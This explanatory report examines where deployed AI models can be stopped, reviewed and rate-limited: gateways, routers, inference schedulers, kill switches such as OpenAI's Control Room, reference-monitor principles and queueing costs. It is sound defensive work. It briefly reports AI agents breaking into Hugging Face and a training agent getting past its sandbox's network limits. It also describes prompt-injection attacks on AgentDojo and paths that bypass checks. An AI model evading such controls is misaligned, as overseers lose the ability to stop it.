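# Single chokepoints for stopping, reviewing and rate-limiting deployed AI models

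## What is a chokepoint in AI serving, and what is it meant to enforce?

In AI serving, a chokepoint is a component that every request to a model, or every action the model takes through a tool, must pass through to complete. Serving means running a trained model for its users, which large AI companies do on thousands of processors in several data centres. Whoever controls a chokepoint can in principle stop the model there, review what it produces, or limit how fast it works. Interest in chokepoints rose after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. By August, US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on the site of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

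### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks the shop's AI assistant why a refund has not arrived. The shop does not own the model behind the assistant. Its software sends the question and the conversation so far as a request to the company that hosts the model. The request reaches that company's gateway, which is software that receives all requests to a model or a tool, checks them and forwards those it allows. The gateway identifies the paying account, looks up its remaining allowance, and may scan the text.

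A router then picks a replica, one running copy of the model, which usually occupies several GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic). Each replica holds the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Running the trained model to produce a reply is called inference, and a program called the inference engine does this on the GPUs, computing the reply piece by piece. The engine can therefore stop a reply partway through as well as prevent it from starting.

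The model has no record of the payment, so it outputs a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here the tool is a look-up in the shop's payment system. Nothing happens outside the model until another program reads the text and acts on it. *Metis* (2026), a design for software at this boundary, sets out what that program must determine: which component admits the call, where it comes in the order of other calls, and how its result gets into the record. Once the program admits the call, a tool server runs the look-up with a password or key for the payment system. The result comes back as text, the shop's software sends the whole conversation through the gateway a second time, and the model writes the customer an answer.

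An agent is a model that runs in a loop, making tool calls and acting on their results, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes tools as the way agents cause side effects, and proposes a fixed series of steps for every tool call. Software checks the form of the call, then the policy that applies, then risks such as sensitive data leaking, and then the cost and rate budget. If the call passes, the tool runs with as few privileges as the job allows. Software then checks the output and adds a permanent log entry.

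The provider and the shop between them thus have several places at which to refuse, record or slow the refund question:

| Place | Refuse | Record | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway to the model | Return an error | Account, time, text of the request | Queue it, or charge it to an allowance |
| Router | Assign no replica | Which replica served it | Wait for a free replica |
| Inference engine | Decline to start, or break off | Input and output | Cap the output per second |
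| Software that reads the tool call | Leave the call unexecuted | Tool, inputs, result | Hold the call for approval |
| Tool server and network exit | Withhold the key, block the destination | Destination and data sent | Cap the number of calls |

Each further step an agent takes requires new inference, so an engine that blocks the request will prevent the agent's next decision. Blocking it won't cancel a payment that a tool is already making.

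### A filter on the usual path

The software in any row of that table may or may not be a chokepoint, depending on whether a request can complete without going through it.

Many companies route all their staff's use of outside models through one internal gateway. *Central proxy choke point*, from sysdesign-wiki, describes a version in which only the gateway holds the keys to the model providers, so a developer's laptop cannot connect to them directly. If one developer pastes a personal key into a settings file, the gateway becomes a filter on the usual path, which anyone with a reason to avoid it can bypass. It still carries nearly all the traffic, and its logs look as full as before.

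Someone therefore has to list the paths to find out whether a chokepoint is real, because watching traffic will not show it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system for agents. Its first version claimed 123 paths from agents to the system, all of them checked. A recount in July 2026 found 59 paths, of which 43 were subject to a check, and the author withdrew the earlier claim. The checks did cover the tool calls and the functions that the system offers to agents. Six open paths remained among the system calls, which are requests that a program makes directly to the core of the operating system. This is one author's measurement of one small system, but it suggests that a claim of full coverage deserves little trust until someone has counted the paths.

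The security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch in November 2026. *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* (Cybernews) cites a press release saying that a defender can use it to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent a relaunch and cut its network access. *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a narrower account, in which the feature can block access to models through an AI gateway, but controls on devices, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development. If the narrower account is right, the switch would not block an agent that reaches its model without going through the gateway.

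### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a strict version of this idea for more than fifty years. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a study of how to make that safe. The danger that concerned Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs of his own. A barrier around the machine is useless against such a person, who is already inside. (An agent with a code tool is in much the same position.)

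The study's answer was the reference monitor: the notion that a mechanism validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the hardware and software that implement it:

- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

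One condition is that the mechanism must always be invoked. Anderson argued that if the operator suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves. In an AI service, a maintenance script with direct access to a replica therefore counts as part of the gateway, and must be as hard to corrupt and as easy to verify as the rest of it.

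Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial system of the time, the GCOS III operating system on the HIS 635 computer, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the supervisor to read or write anything outside that area, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor was also far too large to verify if treated as the monitor itself, at 200,000 or 300,000 instructions. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken in.

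Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder made the first of these demands a general design principle, which they called complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. This applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also urged scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They argued for keeping the mechanism small because normal use doesn't exercise improper access paths, so only line-by-line inspection will find them.

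The following chapters use these conditions (always invoked, tamper-proof, small enough to verify) to test every candidate chokepoint. A component can meet all three and still be of limited use, because Anderson's concept assumes that the system knows who each user is, that the machines and communication lines are physically safe, and that the hardware works.

The check must also happen before an action takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts each system call before the operating system executes it, so a denied operation never runs; the paper contrasts this with tools that observe events and react afterwards. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalises the sequence. The monitor suspends the agent, works out the state $s'$ that the proposed tool call would produce from the current state $s$, and applies the policy to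 $s'$. If the policy blocks the call, the monitor discards $s'$, stays at $s$ and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and $s'$ becomes the new state.

A monitor of this sort must decide immediately, often without knowing what the user intended. *Kairos* (2026) argues that it will therefore err by either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. The paper's third option is to hold the effect in a staging area and release or refuse it later. This is an important addition to the 1972 account, because a person can review an action before it takes effect only if something can hold it.

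### What a stop, a review and a rate limit each need

Stopping a model requires authority over every copy of it but little else, as shown by Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November 2026 for its internal research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job obtains an identifier from a central service and includes it in every request for model output. The inference engine checks with the service whether that job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a researcher has the service mark the identifier as terminated, and the engines refuse the job's later requests. Enforcing the stop this way doesn't require anyone to read the model's output.

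It requires a correct identifier, and Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point about the source of a request. It also cuts off only that job's model output. The job's own code may keep running without it, as CIOL notes in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, and the same engine may keep serving other jobs.

Reviewing a model's activity requires access to the content, time and judgement. It also takes compute. OpenAI puts the compute needed for its expanded monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A review can also catch a problem without stopping it. *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, in Diario TI, describes a September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent in training got round the network restrictions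 of its test environment and queried an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

Enforcing a rate limit across several gateways requires a shared count that stays current. Suppose a customer may send 100 requests a minute and the provider runs ten gateways. If each gateway keeps its own count, the customer can send 100 requests through each, for a total of 1,000 a minute, without any gateway detecting a breach. The gateways don't need to read the requests or control the replicas to enforce the limit.

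A component can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. A gateway that receives only encrypted text can count requests but can't review them, and a monitor that reads everything may be unable to end a run.

### One authority on many machines

A chokepoint for a large model can be a single authority whose decisions every machine applies, but it can't be a single piece of hardware. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that companies can switch off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them and have no single off switch. In Control Room, a job may use several models in different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs, but a termination applies to that job on any engine and with any model, according to Diario TI.

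OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code of their own jobs and change it often, whereas few code paths lead to inference. This matches Anderson's argument for a small mechanism. The design is weaker on the condition that the check always be invoked, because the engines cache earlier authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this shortcut, and it is why a stop can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to bring the delay to zero. It also searches continuously for models running outside the system, which is sensible but implies that a second path is possible. CIOL found no independent performance results, so the 35 seconds is the company's own figure.

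An operator can also stop a model through the control plane, which starts, stops and configures replicas but does not carry user traffic. Shutting down replicas this way ends all their work at once, including work for legitimate users. Raj reports that OpenAI's infrastructure for serving outside customers is more centralised than its research systems and can already take down a model when required. However, a control plane can only shut down the replicas it has a record of.

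When the check itself breaks, a chokepoint can fail open, letting every request through, or fail closed, blocking them all. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured refusal as the default, partly because people complain within minutes when a mechanism wrongly refuses, but may not notice in normal use when it wrongly permits. Control Room fails closed, so if the service goes down, the engines deny all requests until it returns. This already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in the Russian outlet The Insider.

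The drawback of failing closed is that an outage of the check also stops everything behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as a security violation, and they advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users depend on, which a chokepoint is by definition. They offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a provider that fails closed has decided that an interruption would do less harm to this system than an unchecked request.

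## Where is there a single point in a service spread over many GPU clusters?

The single authority behind a chokepoint is usually a record or rule, such as an account database, that many copies of a component check. Layers differ in how many copies they have and in what traffic bypasses them to reach the GPUs.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed public account of such a service. Anthropic published it after three faults degraded the output of its Claude models in August and September 2025. Customers could reach Claude through Anthropic's own API (the interface their software sends requests to), Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models ran on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and engineers had to validate every infrastructure change on all three.

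One of the faults was in the routing. From 5 August, some ordinary requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to a separate pool of servers that Anthropic kept for requests with very long inputs. The misrouted share was 0.8 percent at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased it, and it reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. On Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18 percent, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 percent. A single router with one set of rules would be unlikely to produce such different figures, so the three platforms probably had at least partly separate routing.

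Anthropic deployed the router fix on 4 September. It finished the rollout on its own platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, and on Bedrock by 18 September, so fixing the router clearly meant changing it in several places. The two weeks are a poor guide to how long an emergency stop would take, because engineers normally try a change on a small group of servers first.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. This is far more than the share of requests, because someone who sends many requests has many chances to hit the fault. The same arithmetic applies to a check with a small gap in it. If each request slips past with probability $q$, independently of the others, then an agent that makes $n$ requests gets at least one through with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For a gap of one in a thousand and an agent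 that makes a thousand requests, that is 63 percent. (Anthropic's misrouting wasn't independent in this way. Its routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse time than others.)

### From the network edge to the router

A request first reaches an edge load balancer, which spreads connections over the gateways. If the gateways decrypt the traffic, the load balancer can read only network addresses, volume and timing. An operator can use it to cut off an address or divert a whole region, but not to single out one of several customers who share an address.

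The gateway has the account details and the text. Envoy AI Gateway's *InferencePool Support* lists rate limits based on tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), cost tracking, and changes to requests and responses among this layer's functions. If all gateways check identity and quota against one account database, that database is the first useful single point on the path, because revoking a key there closes the account at every gateway. The remaining quota is harder to centralise because it changes with every request.

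The router comes next. Many operators run their models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across a cluster of machines. An official Kubernetes project, the Gateway API Inference Extension, standardises routing to models. According to Kubernetes' *Introduction*, the gateway chooses a pool of replicas, a component called the endpoint picker chooses one replica from that pool, and the gateway forwards the request to that replica.

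The open-source serving system llm-d follows this pattern. According to llm-d, its proxy "parks" each request while it consults the picker, so no request on this path proceeds without an answer. llm-d's *Endpoint Picker (EPP)* says the proxy sends the picker the full headers and body. The picker can then queue the request, rank it by priority and keep one customer from crowding out the rest.

This makes the picker a strong candidate for a chokepoint, since it can read and hold a request. Kubernetes' *Flow Control Layer User Guide* recommends short queues at the replicas and a central queue in the picker, so that the replica is chosen as late as possible. This is meant to improve efficiency, but it also helps with control, because an operator can still refuse a request waiting in the central queue. Griffith and Saini (2026) report in *llm-d flow control* that this feature is generally available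 in Red Hat AI Inference 3.5, a commercial product. The default time limit for a request in llm-d version 0.9 is 60 seconds, which is enough for an automatic check but too short for most human reviews.

A picker isn't necessarily a single point of control for the whole service, because Kubernetes allows each picker to serve only one pool, while one route may lead to several pools. Each picker can also run in several copies. In llm-d 0.9, standby copies route traffic themselves instead of returning an error, so shutting down the lead copy doesn't stop the pool. A picker reads its configuration only when it starts, so a new rule takes full effect only after every copy has restarted.

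If the picker stops responding, what happens to a request depends on a setting described in Kubernetes' *API Reference*. The gateway drops the request under `FailClose`, the default, but under `FailOpen` it selects a replica itself and forwards the request there. Switching off a picker set to `FailOpen` would therefore remove the queue and the limits but leave the model running.

NVIDIA's Dynamo, another serving system, has two possible entrances. NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture* describes one, in which Dynamo's frontend receives requests and its router chooses the workers (the processes that run the model). In the other, a picker chooses the worker, and a Kubernetes gateway forwards the request to a small frontend beside that worker. NVIDIA's *Gateway API Routing Architecture* specifies that this frontend should only forward requests, because otherwise it would choose a worker a second time.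 An operator who puts a check at one entrance therefore has to confirm that nobody can use the other.

### Many users in one pass

Each replica has its own scheduler, which decides what the GPUs work on next. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic) describes the scheduler in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. It has a queue of waiting requests and a queue of running ones. In each cycle, it selects requests, runs them through the model in one forward pass, appends the new tokens to the replies, and removes any request that has finished. With this method, called continuous batching, requests join and leave between passes, so a short reply doesn't have to wait for a long one to end.

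Suppose the engine is partway through replies to users A and B when user C sends a prompt of 500 tokens. The next pass can process all 500 together with the latest token from A's reply and the latest from B's. The engine joins these 502 tokens into one sequence, and a mask prevents each user's text from influencing the others' replies. The pass produces the next token for A and for B, and the first for C. If A's reply is now complete, user D can take A's place in the following pass.

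A model first reads the prompt (prefill) and then generates the reply (decode). Prefill speed usually depends on how fast the GPU can calculate, whereas decode speed depends on how fast it can move data from memory, since each pass loads all the model's weights to produce one token per user. Providers batch requests because loading the weights once for fifty users takes much less time than loading them fifty times.

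Some services run prefill and decode on separate GPUs because the two stages have different needs. According to NVIDIA, the router in Dynamo first chooses a prefill worker, which processes the prompt, and then a decode worker, which receives the intermediate results and streams the reply through the frontend. An operator could in principle add a check before each of these two routing decisions.

A large model needs more memory than one GPU has. Anthropic divides its models across tens of chips or more. One common method is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of each layer's weights, computes its part for every user in the batch, and exchanges results with the others before the next layer. According to Gordic, when vLLM runs on a group of eight GPUs, it puts each piece of work in a queue that eight worker processes read, then collects the answer from one of them. No GPU in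 the group can complete a request alone, so if one halts, the pass can't finish and the whole replica stalls.

### Limits for one user and a stop for all

The GPUs process a batch as one block of numbers and don't use the customer's identity. The scheduler still tracks each request separately and can drop one between passes. A provider could therefore include the customer's identity in each request and have the scheduler enforce a limit. But each replica would keep its own count, so a customer could use up to the full limit on every replica, as with uncoordinated gateways.

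By default, llm-d now uses sticky routing: it sends a request to the replica that has already processed the most similar text, and tries others once that replica reaches a saturation threshold. A limit inside each replica's engine would therefore seem to work while the service was quiet. When the service was busy and the provider most needed the limit, a user's requests would spread across replicas and could exceed it. The limit would also save little computation, because removing one user from a batch of fifty would still require the GPUs to load all the weights for the other forty-nine.

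A complete stop doesn't require the engine to know who anyone is. A reply of 500 tokens usually takes about 500 passes, and the scheduler can halt between any two of them. vLLM already has a pause function, though its purpose is to let operators replace a model's weights during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model generates attempts and learns from their scores. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes three modes:

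| Mode | Requests already running | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| `abort` | End at once and return partial results | Rejected until someone resumes the engine |
| `wait` | Run to the end | Rejected until someone resumes the engine |
| `keep` | Freeze, then continue on resumption | Accepted and queued |

For a safety stop, `abort` is the best choice because `wait` would let a harmful reply finish and `keep` would only postpone it. Even with `abort`, the engine may treat a request as already running if it arrives just as the pause begins, and it still accepts input to a streaming session that was open before the pause.

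The scope of the pause depends on how the operator has connected the engines. If vLLM balances the load between its own copies, one call pauses them all. If the engines are independent and sit behind an outside proxy, the operator must send the pause to each one, so the number of replicas matters most in this arrangement.

The web address for the pause function exists only in a development mode. vLLM's *Security*, written for an older release, warns operators never to enable this mode in production, because it exposes functions an attacker could use to take control of the engine. A production service would therefore need to build the pause into its own management software. In that older release, anyone who could reach the server could use the pause address and some inference addresses without a key. The guide advises putting a proxy in front of the server to block every address except those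 customers need. The network must also block direct access to the engines.

### What skips each point

The reply returns through the server that accepted the request and then through the gateway, which can cut the stream or hold it for inspection. Cutting the stream protects the recipient but doesn't by itself stop the computation. To stop it, the server has to send the engine an abort message.

The table follows the whole path. The last column describes common arrangements, and a provider can close many of the gaps.

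| Point | What it sees | What it can do | Traffic that may skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge load balancer | Network addresses, volume, timing | Block an address, divert a region | Internal research, partner clouds, batch jobs already in a queue |
| Gateway | Account and full text | Refuse, record, alter or slow a request | Internal research, partner clouds, batch jobs with their own gateway |
| Identity and quota check | Key, account, allowance used | Close an account, charge its allowance | Research on staff credentials, customers whose account is with a partner |
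| Router | Request, priority, load on each replica | Hold, reorder or refuse | Research jobs that call an engine directly, partner clouds with their own router |
| Engine's scheduler | Request identifier, tokens, progress of the reply | Drop one request or all of them between passes | Nothing on this replica |
| Prefill and decode GPUs | One block of numbers for the whole batch | Finish the pass or halt it | Nothing on this replica |
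| Output stream | The reply as it forms | Cut, hold or edit it | Batch results saved to a file, research output that stays inside the cluster |

Batch jobs are large sets of requests that a customer submits together, collecting the results later. In llm-d, a separate batch gateway accepts these jobs, and another program takes requests from a message queue and sends them to the router. A check at the gateway for live traffic would miss batch requests, but a check at the router would catch both kinds because live traffic passes through it too.

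Research traffic is harder to route through a single point. Reinforcement learning can require thousands of generated replies for each training step, and training software often distributes them with its own load balancer. Version 0.9 of llm-d introduced early integrations that replace that load balancer with llm-d's routing, but its developers still class the work as incubating. A check in the inference engines, as in OpenAI's Control Room, covers these jobs whatever route they take.

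Requests through partner clouds can skip every layer down to the router, as the different misrouting rates suggest. This separation helps contain mistakes, whereas a mistake in a shared component can reach every user. When Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API on 25 August, some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their replies, but customers on the partner platforms were unaffected.

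Fewer requests can avoid a check that is closer to the GPUs, but there are more copies of that check, and each copy has less information about the customer. Customer limits and content review therefore fit better at the gateway or router, and a general stop fits better in the engines, so a provider needs controls in both places.

### Points that requests never pass

In the control plane, the cluster scheduler places each replica on machines with free GPUs. According to NVIDIA, Dynamo's planner calculates from live traffic how many workers the service needs, and a program called the operator makes the cluster match the declared configuration. The configuration controls how many replicas run, so if someone kills a replica without changing that number, the software will start another. Setting the number to zero removes every replica that the configuration covers.

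An engine that someone starts by hand can bypass the picker. A Kubernetes pool consists of the running programs that carry certain labels. If the engine lacks those labels, the picker sends it no requests, but it still holds the weights and will answer anyone who can reach it over the network.

Weight distribution is another place to intervene, because a replica can't serve until it has loaded the weights. If all replicas load from one store, blocking the store prevents new ones from starting, and its logs give a count of those that did start. Faster loading methods weaken both the block and the count. For example, llm-d supports a setup in which one replica downloads the weights and the others copy them directly from its GPU memory, which can greatly shorten start-up for large models. The store then records one download however many replicas start, and blocking it achieves little as long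 as one running replica can still pass on a copy.

A provider can tighten this by encrypting the stored weights and keeping the decryption key in a separate service. To get the key, a new replica must prove its identity to the service. In stricter designs, the hardware also signs a measurement of the loaded software (remote attestation), and the service compares this measurement with a list of approved versions. If the checks pass, the service releases the key and the replica decrypts the weights into memory.

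Key release is an attractive chokepoint because the service handles one request each time a replica starts, rather than one for every user query, so it can be small and slow without affecting customers. Its small size also suits Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to verify. A provider could also require replicas in partner clouds to use the same service, which would give the provider a single point of control over sites where it controls little else.

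But the key service can block a replica only at start-up. A running replica already has the decrypted weights and will go on serving without the key. If replicas restart once a week, spread evenly over the days, and the provider stops releasing the key today, about six-sevenths of them will still be running tomorrow. A replica can also start without the key if the decrypted weights are copied from another GPU's memory, unless the copying software needs permission from the key service. Withholding the key is therefore mainly useful for preventing restarts after something else has shut the replicas down.

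### Counting the points

This example uses an invented provider with 400 replicas of 8 GPUs each, or 3,200 GPUs. The provider runs 100 replicas in each of its three regions, and two partner clouds run 60 and 40 replicas. Each region has 2 edge load balancers and 20 gateways, and each partner cloud has 2 edge load balancers and 10 gateways. Every site has one cluster and two pools, one for short inputs and one for long inputs, and each pool has three copies of its picker. The example makes the generous assumption that the partners use the same serving software as the provider.

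To stop all inference by acting at a single layer, the provider needs this many points to obey:

| Layer | Provider's regions | Partner clouds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge load balancers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Gateways, which also carry the output stream | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Account databases | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Copies of the picker | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Engine schedulers | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| GPUs | 2,400 | 800 | 3,200 |
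| Cluster schedulers | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Acting at the points in the first four rows stops only the traffic that passes through them. Halting 400 GPUs would be enough, fewer than the GPU row lists, because stopping one in each group of eight stalls the replica. The table omits weight stores and the key service because they can't stop a replica that is already running, though a single key service could prevent restarts at all five sites.

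Using fewer control points makes a complete stop more likely, but each failure can leave more replicas running. If each point carries out a stop command with a probability of 99.9 percent, independently of the rest, then all 5 cluster schedulers do so 99.5 percent of the time, all 80 gateways 92 percent and all 400 engines only 67 percent. A cluster scheduler that fails can leave 100 replicas running, while an engine that fails leaves one. The expected number of replicas still running is 0.4 for both layers. The provider is choosing between frequent small failures and rare large ones, and for a dangerous model it might reasonably prefer the small ones, provided that it can find and shut down the remaining replicas.

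A gateway that misses the stop order can end up handling more than its usual share of the traffic. Load balancers commonly send traffic away from servers that return errors. If 19 of a region's 20 gateways refuse all requests, the load balancers may treat them as faulty and send all the region's requests to the twentieth, which can still reach all 100 replicas.

The independence assumption is also too optimistic, since copies of the same program tend to fail together. A bad configuration could make all the pickers fail to carry out an order at once. The points in the partner column work only if the partner has agreed to carry out orders and built the means to do so. The provider can end 300 replicas through its own three cluster schedulers, but ending the other 100, which use 800 GPUs, depends on the partners.

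## Must requests pass one at a time, and what does that cost?

Requests have to be serialised, or handled one after another in a single order, only at the moment of admission, which can last a fraction of a millisecond. Without this, a provider couldn't keep an exact count or establish whether a request came before or after a stop. Serialising whole replies would leave nearly all the provider's GPUs idle.

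### What a single order provides

Suppose an account has one request left in its allowance, and two requests arrive at different gateways at the same moment. Each gateway reads the same count and admits its request. The account has exceeded its limit, although each gateway applied the rule correctly to the count it read. Programmers call this a race between time of check and time of use. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, cites such races as the reason a successful check must stay protected until the system has acted on it. If a single counter serves both gateways and finishes one request before starting the next, the allowance is already zero when it checks the second request.

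A single order also gives a stop an exact position among the requests. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which every agent has its own shared log. *AgileLog* (2026) defines a shared log as a durable, linearizably ordered sequence of records. Every reader therefore finds the same records in the same order, and if one record was written before the writing of another began, it comes first. In LogAct, a driver asks the model for the next action and appends it to the log as an intention. Voters read the intention and append votes, a decider appends a commit or an abort, and an executor carries out only the actions the decider has committed.

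Policy changes go into the same log. In one example from the paper, a second driver takes over from the first at position 9, while the first is still writing an intention that lands at position 10. Every component must ignore that intention, even though the two drivers wrote at the same time. A stop order could work the same way, voiding every intention after it.

### What the queue costs

If a checker takes $s$ seconds per request, it can handle at most $\mu = 1/s$ requests a second. At 5 milliseconds each, that is 200 a second. Delays build up well before this limit because requests arrive irregularly, so some find others ahead of them. The simplest model of this, the M/M/1 queue, has one server, random arrivals at an average rate $\lambda$, and checking times that vary randomly around their mean. The mean time from arrival to the end of the check is

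$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

At 180 requests a second, $W$ is $1/(200-180)$ seconds, or 50 milliseconds, ten times as long as the check itself.

| Requests per second | Share of capacity | Mean time | Slowest 1 percent take at least | Mean number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 10 ms | 46 ms | 1 |
| 180 | 90% | 50 ms | 230 ms | 9 |
| 195 | 97.5% | 200 ms | 0.9 s | 39 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 1 s | 4.6 s | 199 |
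| 200 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The last column comes from Little's law, $L = \lambda W$. The average number of requests in a system, $L$, equals their arrival rate, $\lambda$, multiplied by the average time each one spends there, $W$. The law holds for any system that keeps up with its arrivals over the long run, whatever their pattern. The other columns depend more on the queueing model. If every check took exactly 5 milliseconds, the mean time at 180 requests a second would be 27.5 milliseconds instead of 50. But agents may send calls in bursts, which makes queues longer than the model predicts.

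Little's law also gives the traffic that the invented provider with 400 replicas would send to a checker. If each replica works on 50 replies at once and a reply takes 10 seconds, then 20,000 replies are in progress and 2,000 requests arrive each second, ten times what the 5-millisecond checker can handle. To keep the mean time a request spends at the checker to 1 millisecond, a single checker would have to handle 3,000 requests a second, or about 0.33 milliseconds each.

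Passing requests one at a time is feasible if the serial step is short. Many gateways can scan text in parallel, spending perhaps 50 milliseconds on each request. Only the final step, such as updating the count, then has to go through the single queue. If that step takes a tenth of a millisecond, the queue can handle 10,000 requests a second. Because a stop or a rule change may arrive during the scan, the final step also has to confirm that no stop has arrived and that the scan used the current rules.

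### Splitting the queue

A provider can also give each account its own queue, or assign groups of accounts to separate checkers. If traffic is spread evenly across twelve of the 5-millisecond checkers, each gets about 167 requests a second, and requests take 30 milliseconds on average. An account's count stays exact as long as the account always uses the same checker.

The provider gives up any order between accounts. It can add up the twelve counts, but unless it freezes them all first, it reads each one at a slightly different time, so the total is approximate. A general stop has to reach twelve queues, and some will go on admitting requests after others have halted. A customer who spreads work over many accounts gets many separate allowances. One very busy account still can't exceed the speed of its checker. (The algorithms that let several machines share one limit are the subject of the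 next chapter.)

### One log on several machines

A queue kept on one machine is lost if that machine fails. A consensus algorithm such as Raft avoids this by keeping copies of one log on several servers, usually three or five. The servers elect a leader, which gives each new entry the next position in the log and sends it to the others. Once a majority has stored the entry, the leader treats it as committed and replies. If the leader fails, the remaining servers elect another, and the voting rules ensure that the new leader's log contains every committed entry. Five servers can therefore lose any two and continue with the committed entries in the same order.

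Consensus adds delay because each entry needs a round trip to enough servers to make a majority. Within a data centre this may take about a millisecond, but between continents it can take a hundred or more. The leader can send many entries in one trip, which protects throughput but doesn't shorten the trip. If the network splits, servers on the side without a majority can't admit anything, so consensus preserves the order but reduces availability.

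A slow log can disrupt services nearly as much as a broken one. Google Cloud reports that network congestion in its us-west1 region once slowed the consensus protocol of Spanner, its distributed database. The delays caused timeouts and errors in services that depended on Spanner, including storage, Kubernetes, and identity and access management.

For a single agent, these delays hardly matter. Balakrishnan and colleagues timed an agent that wrote, compiled and ran a small program in about 30 seconds. Most of that time went on inference, even when the log was in a geographically distributed store, and the decider's share was too small to see on their chart. Review added more time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack an agent, attacks on an older model succeeded 48.2 percent of the time without a defence. A voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4 percent but also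 blocked useful work. Adding a second voter, a language model, restored most of that work, but tasks then took 82 percent longer than with no defence. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave each agent a separate log, so these results don't show how much a single order across all of a provider's agents would slow them down.

### Can tool calls be serialised where text can't?

One argument for putting the chokepoint at the tools is that tool calls can go through one at a time, whereas text generation can't. Generation itself does need to run in parallel, because producing one reply at a time would use only one of 400 replicas and lose the savings from batching. Checking every token in a single queue would also be impractical, because the 5-millisecond checker could serve only four users at 50 tokens a second each.

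A provider can admit a whole reply with one check, just as it admits a tool call. A chat assistant may make far fewer tool calls than replies, which would make the queue for tool calls shorter. But an agent often makes a tool call after every reply, so there are about as many calls to check as replies.

Another advantage of tool calls is that their order matters only when they affect the same thing. Two agents working on unrelated databases need no common queue. But when agents share something, putting their calls in order may not be enough. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test on a Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find and repair services that were running a faulty software image. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services.

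1. Agent A listed the services that needed repair.
2. Agent B read the name of the image that its service was using, which was the faulty one.
3. Agent B created the trial copy from that image.
4. Agent A repaired the services on its list, which didn't include the new copy.

Both agents reported success, and the cluster was left with a copy of the faulty image that was due to receive live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the right image. A gateway that passed these four steps one at a time would have allowed the same result, because B acted on information it had read before A changed it. Preventing this requires whole tasks to run one at a time, including the time an agent spends generating its next step.

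Lyu and colleagues compared ways to do this on ten pairs of tasks that they had designed to conflict, with ten trials per method for each pair:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Correct in 13 percent of trials |
| Locks on whatever an agent reads or writes | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Run freely, then abort and retry on conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 aborts per trial, 1.83 times the tokens |
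| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5 percent of serial running, 1.15 times the tokens |

Locks did badly because agents read widely and then keep everything they have read locked during a long inference. Retrying discards that inference. CoAgent sets an order when the agents start and lets them run at the same time. If one agent changes something that another has read, the software notifies the second agent, which works out whether its plan needs repair.

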